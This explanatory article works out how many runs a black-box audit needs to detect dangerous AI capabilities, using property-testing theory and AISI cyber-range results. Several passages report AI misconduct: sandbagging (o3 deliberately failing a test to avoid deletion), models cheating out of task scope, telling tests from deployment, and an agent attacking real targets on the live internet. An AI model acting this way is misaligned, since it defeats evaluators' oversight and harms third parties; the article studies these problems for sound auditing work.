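# How many queries a black-box audit needs to detect a dangerous capability

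## What does it mean for an audit to detect a capability by queries?

In a black-box audit, the auditor examines an AI model using only its outputs to inputs the auditor chooses. The auditor works through an API, which lets outside software send the model text and receive its replies, and cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal activity. Time and money limit the number of runs, after which the auditor must say whether the model can carry out some dangerous task, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a novice through producing a pathogen.

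Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least this much access, which they liken to that of an ordinary ChatGPT user. Government bodies already test models for dangerous capabilities. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated the most capable models since November 2023 in domains critical to national security and public safety.

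A query is one input and the output the model returns. When the model acts as an agent, working through many steps with tools, a query is one complete run. The query complexity of a problem is the smallest number of queries with which some procedure can reach the required reliability on every object in the class considered. This is a demanding standard, because an audit that works for most models but fails on an unusual one does not meet it.

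### Property testers

Property testing is the branch of theoretical computer science that studies what a procedure can determine about a very large object by inspecting a small part of it. The object is usually a function f that assigns an answer f(x) to each of n inputs x, and the procedure may query f at any input. A property is a set of such functions. The distance of f from the property is the smallest fraction of f's answers that must be changed to turn f into a function in the set, and f is ε-far from the property when this distance is at least ε.

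Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, defines a tester as a randomised procedure that receives n, ε and the power to query f, and that satisfies two conditions:

- If f has the property, the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- If f is ε-far from the property, the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3.

Neither condition covers functions that lack the property but are closer to it than ε, so the tester may give either answer on them. Any constant above 1/2 would work in place of 2/3, because one can run the tester several times with fresh randomness and take the majority answer. If each answer is wrong with probability 1/3, the majority of three is wrong with probability 7/27, about 26%, and the majority of fifteen with probability about 9%. The error falls exponentially with the number of runs.

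A tester has one-sided error if it never rejects an object that has the property. A single rejection then proves that the object lacks the property, so repeated runs need no vote. A tester that can err in both directions has two-sided error. A tester is adaptive if it chooses each query in light of earlier answers, and non-adaptive if it fixes all its queries in advance. Chen, Servedio and colleagues (2017) point out in *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing* that non-adaptive queries can all run in parallel, which may make up for needing more of them when each query takes a long time.

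The definition above gives all inputs equal weight. Distribution-free testing instead measures distance by an arbitrary distribution that the tester does not know but can draw random samples from. Goldreich (2016) explains in *Ramifications and related topics* that without these samples the tester would have to query every input, because the distribution might put all its weight on any one of them. In tolerant testing, the tester must also accept objects within some small distance ε′ of the property, while rejecting those that are ε-far. This can require many more queries. Goldreich cites a property of yes-or-no functions for which the ordinary tester's query count depends only on ε, while the tolerant tester's grows as a power of n.

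Property testing developed partly around program checking, which is similar to auditing. In *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (1998) credit Ronitt Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan with first formulating it. They describe how programmers often check that a program has some properties of the function it should compute before checking that it computes the function. Their paper extended the idea to arbitrary distributions over inputs and to graphs. For several graph properties, they found testers whose number of queries does not depend on the size of the graph.

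### From testers to audits

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, apply this framework to AI models. In each query, the model M produces an output M(x), and a labelling function φ, which may be a program, another model or a human expert, labels it. The function under test is f(x) = φ(x, M(x)). In an audit for a dangerous capability, x is a task, and f(x) is 1 if the grader finds that the model succeeded and 0 otherwise. The property is "never succeeds at these tasks", and only the function that is 0 everywhere has it. The distance from f to this property is the share of answers that would have to change, which is the share of tasks at which the model succeeds. The other terms carry over as follows.

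| Property testing | Audit for a dangerous capability |
|---|---|
| Object | The model, together with the grader |
| Distribution over inputs | The mix of tasks from which the auditor draws |
| Having the property | The model never succeeds at these tasks |
| ε-far from the property | The model succeeds on at least a share ε of them |
| Accept | The auditor reports no sign of the capability |
| Reject | The auditor reports that the capability is present |
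| Accepting an ε-far object | A miss, with probability at most η |
| Rejecting an object with the property | A false alarm, with probability at most α |

The obvious tester draws tasks at random, runs the model on each and rejects the model if any run succeeds. It has one-sided error, because it cannot reject a model that never succeeds. The number of failures required before it can accept depends on ε and η, not on the number of tasks in the collection.

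All this assumes that the model stays the same. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) formalises query-based audits for fairness, using a lending company as its example. It notes that a company could switch models after the audit. If the new model agreed with the old one on the auditor's queries, the audit record would not reveal the change.

An auditor needs the gap between "never" and "at least a share ε" because without it, the number of queries required grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Suppose the auditor wanted to tell a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds at exactly one of n tasks. Both models give the same answers until the auditor tries that task, so choosing queries adaptively doesn't help. If the task is placed at random in the list, m queries find it with probability at most m/n. The auditor must accept the incapable model with probability at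 least 2/3 and the other with probability at most 1/3, so m/n must be at least 1/3. A list of 3,000 tasks would therefore require at least 1,000 queries, and no feasible number of queries would be enough for a domain as large as all possible prompts.

The same thing happens with less lopsided properties. Goldreich considers whether more than half the bits in an n-bit string are ones. An exact answer requires at least n/3 queries, by an argument much like the one above. But a tester that may ignore borderline strings needs only on the order of 1/ε² queries, regardless of the string's length.

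Goldreich lists several situations in which it makes sense for a tester to ignore borderline cases. Reading the whole object may be impossible, the objects one meets may all either have the property or be far from it, or an object close to the property may be nearly as good as one that has it. Goldreich and colleagues give the example of a design that an engineer can repair later, at a cost proportional to its distance from a good one. Only the first of these situations clearly holds for dangerous capabilities. A model that has partly acquired a skill may succeed occasionally, which puts it in the borderline region, and even a rare success at building a weapon is too serious to treat as a small defect that the developer can repair later. Choosing ε therefore means judging how much danger to leave unexamined, which the theory of testing does not settle.

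### Presence and absence

An auditor who has seen the model complete the task and has checked the result has shown that the model has the capability, even if it fails on later attempts. The exact counterpart in property testing is a tester that gives evidence when it rejects. For example, when Goldreich and colleagues' tester for k-colourability (whether a graph's vertices can be coloured with k colours so that no two neighbours match) rejects a graph, it returns a small part of the graph that cannot be coloured this way. Anyone can check that part without trusting the tester or repeating its work. In an audit, the transcript of a successful run is the same kind of evidence.

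A series of failures, by contrast, cannot prove that the model lacks the capability, because the model might succeed on a query the auditor did not try. More failures make a high success rate less plausible, but no finite number of them shows that the rate is zero. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test and compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the presumption is that the model lacks the capability, a failed search neither overturns it nor proves it.

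A clean record can support the claim that success is rare on the stated set of tests. It does not by itself show that the capability is absent on every input or that it will not appear in use, though people often infer both. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests are in general not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when the request came in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release, and no number of requests in plain English would have revealed it.

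The asymmetry already affects release decisions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The companies did this without having shown that the models could give such help, which in effect reverses the presumption that a model lacks a capability until tests detect it.

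### Where the translation strains

In property testing, a function gives the same answer each time it is queried on the same input. A language model usually draws its output at random, so it can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the model as an oracle that returns a response drawn from a probability distribution for each query, and defines reliability as the average score of those responses. The share ε then becomes an average over both tasks and runs. An auditor who runs each randomly drawn task once can't distinguish a model that always succeeds on 1% of tasks from one that succeeds 1% of the time on every task. The difference matters because an attacker using the second model can retry any task until it succeeds.

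An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows how much runs can vary. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Someone who looked at one run picked at random would have had a 92% chance of seeing no such action. Some of the variation may be between models rather than between runs of the same model.

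Graders also make mistakes. The proof of presence depends on a *verified* success, and a model can pass a task without doing what the task was meant to measure. AISI reports that every model it checked for cheating, meaning actions outside the scope of the task, attempted it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If a grader wrongly passes even 1% of failed runs, an incapable model has a 63% chance of at least one pass in 100 independent runs, and the tester that rejects on any success no longer has one-sided error. The auditor must then either check each apparent success by hand or use tolerant testing. If the grader instead overlooks real successes, the audit is more likely to miss the capability.

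Some tasks may have no agreed correct answer. Couteau and colleagues therefore allow for two graders, one working for the model's owner and one for the auditor, who may disagree completely on a share ρ of inputs and by at most γ on the rest. Their average disagreement is at most κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ. The paper's protocols, which let the auditor check the owner's evaluation with little effort, work when the gap between the rates to accept and the rates to reject exceeds 2κ. If the graders contradict each other on 2% of tasks and agree on the rest, the protocols need a gap of more than four percentage points, which is wide for a rare capability.

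A model may behave differently when tested than when in use. The tester's guarantee applies only to the function it queried, so it doesn't cover different behavior in deployment. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real deployment more often than they used to, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. A model sandbags when it performs below its real capability on an evaluation, whether by its own choice or because someone trained it to. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, add that sandbagging could arise by accident, for instance when a developer tries to remove a dangerous skill by further training but only suppresses it.

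There is some evidence that models can underperform deliberately. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the model o3 a chemistry test along with a planted note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted a failing set. Because the researchers planted the incentive, the experiment shows that a model can do this but is little evidence of how often it happens unprompted. A model whose capability appears only on inputs with a hidden trigger is harder to audit. For such models, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves lower bounds on the error of any black-box method.

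A model can also underperform because the auditor prompted it poorly. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, scaffolding (software that lets a model work in steps) or training an auditor uses to try to get a model's best performance. It can counter unintentional underperformance as well as sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues distinguish it from detecting sandbagging, which must also avoid flagging models that aren't sandbagging. In the terms of property testing, each elicitation method turns the model into a different function, so failures under one method leave the others untested. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't state the elicitation used is only a claim about a testing configuration.

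Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that the auditor look for the performance a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of prompting, fine-tuning or extra computing time. But further improvement is always possible, so the search has no natural end. An auditor could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative to be a good use of safety work. It leaves the right amount of effort as an open question.

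## How many failed runs does it take to rule out a given success rate?

A clean record can show that success is rare on the stated tests, and how rare depends on the number of runs. Suppose that each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A single run fails with probability 1 − p, so m runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^m. An auditor who accepts at most a probability η of missing the capability needs (1 − p)^m ≤ η, and taking logarithms gives

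m ≥ ln(1/η) / (−ln(1 − p)).

For small p, −ln(1 − p) is only slightly larger than p, so ln(1/η)/p runs are always enough and rarely many more than necessary. When η is 5%, ln(1/η) is almost exactly 3, so 3/p runs are enough. The table gives the exact counts and the chance that a model with each success rate fails ten runs in a row.

| Success rate per run (p) | Runs to detect it with 95% probability | Runs to detect it with 99% probability | Chance that 10 runs all fail |
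|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 13 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 99% |

A capability that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many runs to detect, but cutting the risk of a miss from 5% to 1% takes only about 50% more. For a rate of 0.001, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* gives 2,996 runs for a 5% risk and 4,606 for a 1% risk, slightly more than the table because it uses the approximation. It also shows that the first success takes 1/p runs on average. That average is a poor guide to how long to search, because an auditor who stopped after 1,000 runs would still have a 37% chance of missing a capability with a rate of 0.001.

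The paper states its count as a requirement, but its proof shows only that this many runs are enough. Comparing the capable model with one that never succeeds shows how many are necessary. The incapable model fails every run, so after a record of only failures the auditor may report the capability with probability at most α, the accepted rate of false alarms. The capable model produces the same record with probability (1 − p)^m, and the auditor then misses the capability with probability at least 1 − α. The chance of a miss is therefore at least (1 − α)(1 − p)^m, whatever rule the auditor follows. If the auditor allows no false alarms, this bound gives exactly the count in the table. Allowing 5% reduces the count for a success rate of 0.01 from 299 to 293, but only if the auditor sometimes reports the capability in a model that has failed every run.

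After m failures and no successes, an auditor can rule out any success rate that would have had less than a 5% chance of producing m failures in a row. The limit is about 3/m, which statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty straight failures rule out rates above about 10%, and 300 rule out rates above about 1%. The approximation is slightly too high when m is small. After ten failures it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

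A 95% upper limit on the success rate means that a model with a rate above the limit would have succeeded at least once in at least 95% of audits with the same number of runs. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because calculating that probability also requires a view of how likely the various rates were before the test.

### Telling an acceptable rate from an unacceptable one

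Sometimes an auditor can't treat one success as decisive. The grader may mark some failed runs as successes, or the auditor may want to know whether a new model succeeds more often than an older one already in use. The auditor then has to distinguish a highest acceptable success rate p₀ from a lowest unacceptable rate p₁, by counting successes and rejecting the model if there are too many.

In m runs, the expected numbers of successes at the two rates differ by m(p₁ − p₀). Chance moves the actual number up or down by around √(mp(1 − p)), its standard deviation. The difference grows in proportion to m, but the noise grows only with its square root, so the necessary number of runs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the rates. If both kinds of error may have a probability of 5%, the normal approximation gives

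m ≈ 1.645² × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)².

Telling 5% from 15% takes about 90 runs by this formula. An exact calculation gives 93, where the auditor rejects the model at nine or more successes. If the acceptable rate were zero, 19 runs would be enough to detect a rate of 15%. The number of runs rises quickly as the two rates get closer. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 290 runs, and telling 5% from 6% takes about 5,600.

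Rare events are less noisy, which partly offsets the extra runs needed to detect a smaller gap. Telling 0.5% from 1.5% takes about 1,000 runs, not the 9,000 that a gap ten times smaller might suggest. When the ratio between the two rates stays the same, the number of runs grows roughly as 1/p, as in the simple case.

An auditor may instead want to estimate the rate itself to within a. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, limits the probability of a larger error to 2exp(−2ma²) after m runs, whatever the true rate. So ln(2/η)/(2a²) runs are enough to keep that probability at or below η. At 95% confidence, an accuracy of five percentage points takes 738 runs, and one point takes 18,445. The bound is conservative, especially for rates near 0 or 1, where fewer runs would be enough.

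### Ten attempts at a cyber range

Tests of AI agents often use far fewer runs than this, because each run is long and expensive. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are an example of what an auditor can learn from ten runs. The institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack on its own. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network and requires a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

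According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the first version completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. It failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. The institute then received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, the first time any model had completed Cooling Tower.

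Ten attempts were enough to establish that the capability was present. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often the model succeeds. For 3 successes in 10, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A true rate at the lower end would produce three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and a true rate at the upper end would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from 26% to 88%.

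The later checkpoint succeeded twice as often, but the difference is not statistically significant. If the two versions had the same true success rate, their 9 successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. This doesn't show that the versions were equally capable. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would have needed about 42 runs of each version for an 80% chance of a significant result.

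Other evidence suggests the improvement was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines results from several cybersecurity benchmarks and describes an early version of Mythos Preview and a "much stronger" one from April. If these are the two versions the institute tested, ten attempts at one range were too few to confirm a difference that appeared when Epoch pooled results from many tasks.

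A change of one success means even less. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's model completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while the institute's later post reports 3 of 10. A reader who looked only at the percentages would see the success rate rise by half, from 20% to 30%.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each failed all ten full-length attempts at The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. Ten failures rule out only success rates above 26%. A model that succeeds one time in five would still fail all ten attempts in 11% of such tests. The difference between Opus 4.6's 0 successes in 10 and the first Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 isn't statistically significant, so completions alone don't show that Mythos Preview was better at this range. The average number of steps completed is more informative because every run contributes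 to it. AISI reports 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6.

Very large differences show up in a handful of runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results on Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Even if Sol had only five attempts, equal success rates would produce such a clean split between it and GPT-6.2 Astra about once in 6,000 tests.

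Even when every run succeeds, the true success rate remains uncertain. The 95% interval for 12 successes in 12 runs has a lower bound of 74%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11, the lower bound is 72%, but that excludes a twelfth run that an infrastructure fault cut short. Counting that run as a failure would reduce the bound to 62%. Excluding it is reasonable as long as the fault was unrelated to how the attack was going.

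Sol's failures are also evidence only about its success rate under the conditions tested. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's note that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) or different prompting. More runs under the same conditions would tighten the limit on Sol's success rate under those conditions, but they wouldn't test whether Sol could succeed under different ones.

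### Many attempts at one task

So far p has meant the success rate on whatever the auditor ran. If that was a single task, the count applies only to that task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) classes The Last Ones as a single task, despite its 32 steps and 9 milestones. Ten attempts at it sample the model's behaviour on one simulated network, so they don't measure its success rate across corporate networks.

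Suppose a model always succeeds on 20% of the tasks in some domain and always fails on the rest. An auditor who picks one task at random and runs it ten times has an 80% chance of seeing only failures, and a hundred more runs of the same task wouldn't change that. If the auditor instead draws ten tasks independently and runs each once, the chance of seeing only failures falls to 11%. The formula (1 − p)^m holds when each run uses an independently drawn task, but not when the runs share a task, because they are then not independent evidence about the domain.

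High scores have the same problem. AISI's suite of narrower cybersecurity tasks includes six that it estimates would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six in every run, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Even if the six were a random sample of long tasks, the calculation used for failed runs would rule out only failure rates above 39% on such tasks. AISI notes that a larger sample could include long tasks that are harder or easier for models.

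The institute partly accounts for this in its estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete. It recalculates the estimates 1,000 times, resampling both the tasks and the runs each time, so that the error bars reflect the choice of tasks as well as random variation between runs of the same task. It left the cyber ranges out of these estimates because it had only two at the time.

Auditors rarely sample tasks at random from a well-defined population. They use tasks they can build and grade, and no confidence interval accounts for dangerous tasks that nobody thought to include.

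### Grader errors

The simple count also assumes that a recorded success is a real one. Let s be the probability that the grader passes a run that really succeeded, and f the probability that it passes one that failed. The share of runs that pass is then

q = ps + (1 − p)f = f + p(s − f).

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* derives this formula for probes, which read a model's internal activity, but the algebra is the same for a grader. If the auditor knows s and f, the true rate is p = (q − f)/(s − f). This correction removes the bias but multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/(s − f)².

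Even a small false-positive rate f in the grader makes rare capabilities much harder to detect. Suppose the grader passes every successful run but also wrongly passes 1% of failed runs. An incapable model then passes 1% of its runs, and a model with a true success rate of 1% passes 1.99%. To tell them apart with a 5% chance of each kind of error, the auditor needs about 1,600 runs, compared with 299 for a perfect grader. For a true success rate of 0.1%, the auditor needs about 115,000 runs, compared with 2,995 for a perfect grader.

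These figures assume that the auditor knows f exactly. If the auditor knows only that f is between 0 and 1%, a pass rate of 1% could come from an incapable model and a grader that wrongly passes 1% of failed runs, or from a model that succeeds 1% of the time and a perfect grader. More runs give a more precise estimate of the pass rate, but they can't separate false passes from real successes. Uncertainty about f therefore limits how low a success rate the audit can detect, however many runs it uses.

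To lower the floor, an auditor has to test the grader, and the rule of three applies there too. Showing with 95% confidence that a grader wrongly passes fewer than 0.1% of failures takes about 3,000 known failures, all graded correctly. These also have to resemble the failures in the audit, which is hard to arrange when models cheat, because a cheating run is more likely than an ordinary failure to fool a grader. In the UK institute's check, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs. If one in ten of those cheating runs earned an undeserved pass, they alone would bring f to 1.4%.

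Checking apparent successes by hand usually takes less work. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failures, an audit of 2,995 runs on an incapable model produces about 30 passes, so someone has to read about 30 transcripts instead of 2,995. If the readers make no mistakes, the false-pass rate f falls to zero, and a single confirmed success is again enough to show that the model has the capability.

Reading the runs that the grader passed doesn't recover the successes it missed. If the grader catches a fraction s of real successes, the effective success rate falls from p to ps. A grader that catches 80% therefore raises the number of failed runs needed to rule out a rate of 0.001 from 2,995 to about 3,740. That increase is modest if the grader misses successes at random. But if it consistently misses one method of attack, a model that always uses that method will never pass, and more runs won't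 help.

A correctly graded success can also come from an easier task than the auditor intended. Thesis9 reports that a configuration error in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access to internal systems than planned. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started as attackers who already had a foothold. Their success rates therefore measure how well they moved through a network from that position, and could overstate how often they would break in from outside.

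### Claims of extreme rarity

Software engineers faced the limits of this kind of testing long before anyone audited language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered systems whose failure could kill people, such as flight controls. A common target was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The arithmetic for a rare software failure is the same as for a rare success in an audit. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target at 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

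Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They found that someone whose only evidence is that a system has run for some period without failing should give it only about even odds of running that long again without failing. The audit version starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After m runs without a success, the probability of no success in the next n runs is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1), which is close to one half when n equals m. After 300 failed runs, the auditor should therefore put the probability of at least one success in the next 300 at almost 50%.

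A more optimistic prior gives better odds, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior rather than the test. Anyone who claims that an event is extremely rare has to justify that prior with other evidence, such as evidence about how the system works.

An auditor can run many copies of a model at once, so elapsed time matters less than it does for flight software. Money is more likely to be the obstacle. Constantin gives $168 as the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. If failed runs cost the same, excluding a success rate above 1% would cost about $50,000, excluding one above 0.1% about $500,000, and excluding one above one in a million about $500 million.

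## How does the count grow with the number of domains and elicitation methods?

An auditor who has measured how often a model succeeds at breaking into networks still knows little about how often it succeeds at planning laboratory work. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) work out how many queries it takes to estimate success rates in K domains at once. Each domain is a probability distribution over tasks, and the auditor knows this distribution in full. The auditor wants every estimate to be within a margin a of its true rate, with probability at least 1 − η overall. The paper's impossibility theorem concerns claims about every input, while its results for domains concern average success rates, which sampling can estimate.

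### Unrelated domains

The simplest procedure tests each domain separately. Suppose there are 20 domains, and the auditor wants each estimate to be accurate to within ten percentage points, with a total chance of error of at most 5%. By the union bound, the chance that at least one estimate is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances, so each domain may have an error probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Hoeffding's inequality then gives ln(2/0.0025)/(2 × 0.1²), or 335 runs per domain after rounding up, and 6,700 in total.

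One domain alone would take 185 runs, so 20 domains take 36 times as many. The factor exceeds 20 because more estimates give more chances of error, so each must be more reliable. In general, the procedure takes on the order of K ln(K/η)/a² queries.

Wu and colleagues show that no procedure can avoid the factor of K when the domains are unrelated. In their proof, each domain contains a single task, and a hidden coin flip sets the model's success rate on that task to 1/2 + 2a for heads or 1/2 − 2a for tails. These rates are 4a apart, so an auditor who can estimate all K rates to within a can tell how all K coins landed.

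The coins are independent, so runs in one domain carry no information about the others. Determining which of the two rates a coin has takes on the order of 1/a² runs, because the gap between the rates has to stand out from the noise. If the auditor has n runs in total, at least one domain receives no more than n/K of them on average. When n/K is far below 1/a², the auditor will often misjudge that domain's coin, so n must be at least on the order of K/a². This holds even if the auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers.

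The proof shows how the count grows but gives only a loose lower bound on its size. In the example with 20 domains, setting the two rates just over 2a apart and applying the same inequality gives a minimum of about 650 runs, a tenth of what the simple procedure uses.

### The worst domain

An auditor may care only about the domain in which the model is most capable. Wu and colleagues remark that estimating this one rate takes no fewer queries than estimating all K. Their random coins don't quite show why. If a fair coin gives each of 20 domains the high rate on heads, at least one almost certainly gets it, so the auditor could guess the highest rate without running the model. The difficult case is telling a model with the low rate in every domain from a model with the high rate in just one. The auditor then has to test each domain thoroughly enough to notice if it is the exception.

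Juneja and Krishnasamy (2018), in *Sample complexity of partition identification using multi-armed bandits*, prove a version of this for an auditor who compares K unknown rates with a limit u. If every rate pᵢ is below the limit, the expected number of runs needed to establish this is at least

ln(1/(2.4η)) × Σ 1/D(pᵢ, u), where D(p, u) = p ln(p/u) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − u)).

D measures how quickly evidence accumulates that the success rate isn't u when it is actually p. If the model succeeds 5% of the time in each of 20 domains and the limit is 15%, the bound is about 42 runs per domain, or about 840 in total. If one domain has a rate of 30%, the bound for showing that some domain exceeds the limit is only about 30 runs, all in that domain.

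In practice, the auditor doesn't know in advance where to look. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018) find the same asymmetry in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*. They also show that an auditor who starts by treating all domains alike must do some runs in every domain when the accepted error is small enough. Still, the number of runs needed to clear a model grows with every domain on the list, while most of the runs needed to show that it is dangerous can come from a single domain.

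### Domains that share tasks

Real domains often overlap. Tests of data theft and of ransomware might both include tasks about gaining administrator rights, but in different proportions. One run of such a task is evidence about the success rates in both domains if the auditor corrects for the different proportions.

The amount an auditor can save depends on how well one mix of tasks, q, can stand in for all the domains. The χ² divergence measures how badly q covers a domain p:

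χ²(p‖q) = Σ p(z)²/q(z) − 1,

where the sum runs over all tasks z. It is zero when the two mixes are identical and large when p often includes tasks that q rarely does. For a given q, the worst-covered domain is the one with the largest divergence. The χ²-radius V is the smallest value that this largest divergence can take when the auditor chooses q as well as possible.

Wu and colleagues' procedure then works as follows:

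1. Choose a mix q that comes close to achieving the radius.
2. Draw n tasks from q, run the model once on each, and record 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
3. For each domain i, multiply every result by the weight pᵢ(z)/q(z). A task that makes up 4% of the domain but 1% of q counts four times.
4. Divide the weighted results into equal blocks, average each block, and take the median of the averages as the estimate for domain i.

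The weights remove the bias because task z appears with probability q(z) and counts pᵢ(z)/q(z) times, so its expected contribution is the same as if the auditor had drawn from domain i. The weights also make the results more variable, but the variance of a single weighted result is at most 1 + V. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a block of 8(1 + V)/a² runs is off by more than a with probability at most 1/8.

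The median can be off by more than a only if at least half the block averages are, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of blocks. Taking the median protects the estimate from a few results with very large weights, which could distort a plain average. On the order of ln(2K/η) blocks are enough to bring the error probability for each domain below η/K. The total is then on the order of

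(1 + V) ln(K/η)/a²

queries. The same runs serve every domain, so K appears only inside the logarithm.

For example, suppose that each of 20 domains draws evenly from half of a common pool of tasks, with a different half for each domain. If q draws evenly from the whole pool, each task has weight 2 in the domains that include it and 0 in the others, and the divergence is 1 for every domain. Because no weight exceeds 2, a plain average works, and Hoeffding's inequality gives 1,337 runs for the same accuracy and total error as before, compared with 6,700 for unrelated domains. With 200 domains, the count rises to about 1,800, compared with 90,000 if the domains are unrelated.

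A quick upper bound on the radius is S − 1, where S is the sum over all tasks of the largest probability that any domain gives the task. S is 1 if the domains are identical and K if they share no tasks. In the second case the radius is K − 1, so the formula gives K ln(K/η)/a² again and the auditor saves no queries.

Wu and colleagues also prove that an auditor who draws from a fixed mix q needs at least on the order of V/a² queries. The proof assumes that no domain gives any task a probability more than a constant times (1 + V_q)/a times the one q gives it, where V_q is the largest divergence for that q. They extend the bound to adaptive auditors under a similar assumption, and leave open whether it holds without one.

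Some condition seems necessary because the divergence can be very large due to tasks that barely affect the success rate. Suppose a domain matches q except on a small group of tasks, which has probability 0.001 under the domain and one in a billion under q. The divergence is then about 1,000, but the group can change the domain's success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. An auditor estimating the rate to within ten points can ignore the group, unless the goal is to find a rare and dangerous capability, because the dangerous tasks might all be in that group.

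The count still depends on ln K even when the domains overlap heavily. Wu and colleagues show this with domains that each cover half of a common pool, so the radius is at most 1. The model succeeds slightly more than half the time on tasks in one hidden domain and slightly less than half the time on all others. Estimating every rate accurately would therefore reveal which of the K domains is hidden. That requires on the order of ln K units of information, and each run provides only about a² units, so the count is at least on the order of ln K/a². These results show that the count must grow with V and with ln K, but not that it must always grow with their product, as the upper bound does.

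The method works even for an infinite family of domains if a finite list contains a close match for each domain. Its main practical limitation is that the auditor must know the weight of every task drawn. This is easy for a fixed test suite with stated proportions, but nobody knows the probability that a given attacker would write a given prompt.

### Elicitation methods

Trying K elicitation methods is like testing K unrelated domains. Each run uses exactly one method, so no two methods can share a query, and reweighting doesn't reduce the number of queries needed.

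However, detecting a capability takes fewer runs than estimating K rates. Suppose one of the K methods elicits the capability at rate p, the others never do, and the auditor doesn't know which one works. Only runs under the working method can succeed, so the auditor must run every method as many times as the working one would need if it were known, which multiplies the total by K. At p = 0.3, nine runs per method give a 95% chance of detection, so 50 methods take 450 runs.

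Redistributing runs among the methods can't reduce the total much. If each of the 50 methods is equally likely to be the one that works, an even split gives the lowest chance of a miss. With eight runs each, or 400 in total, that chance is already 5.8%. Choosing later runs based on earlier results doesn't help either, as in the search for one hidden task.

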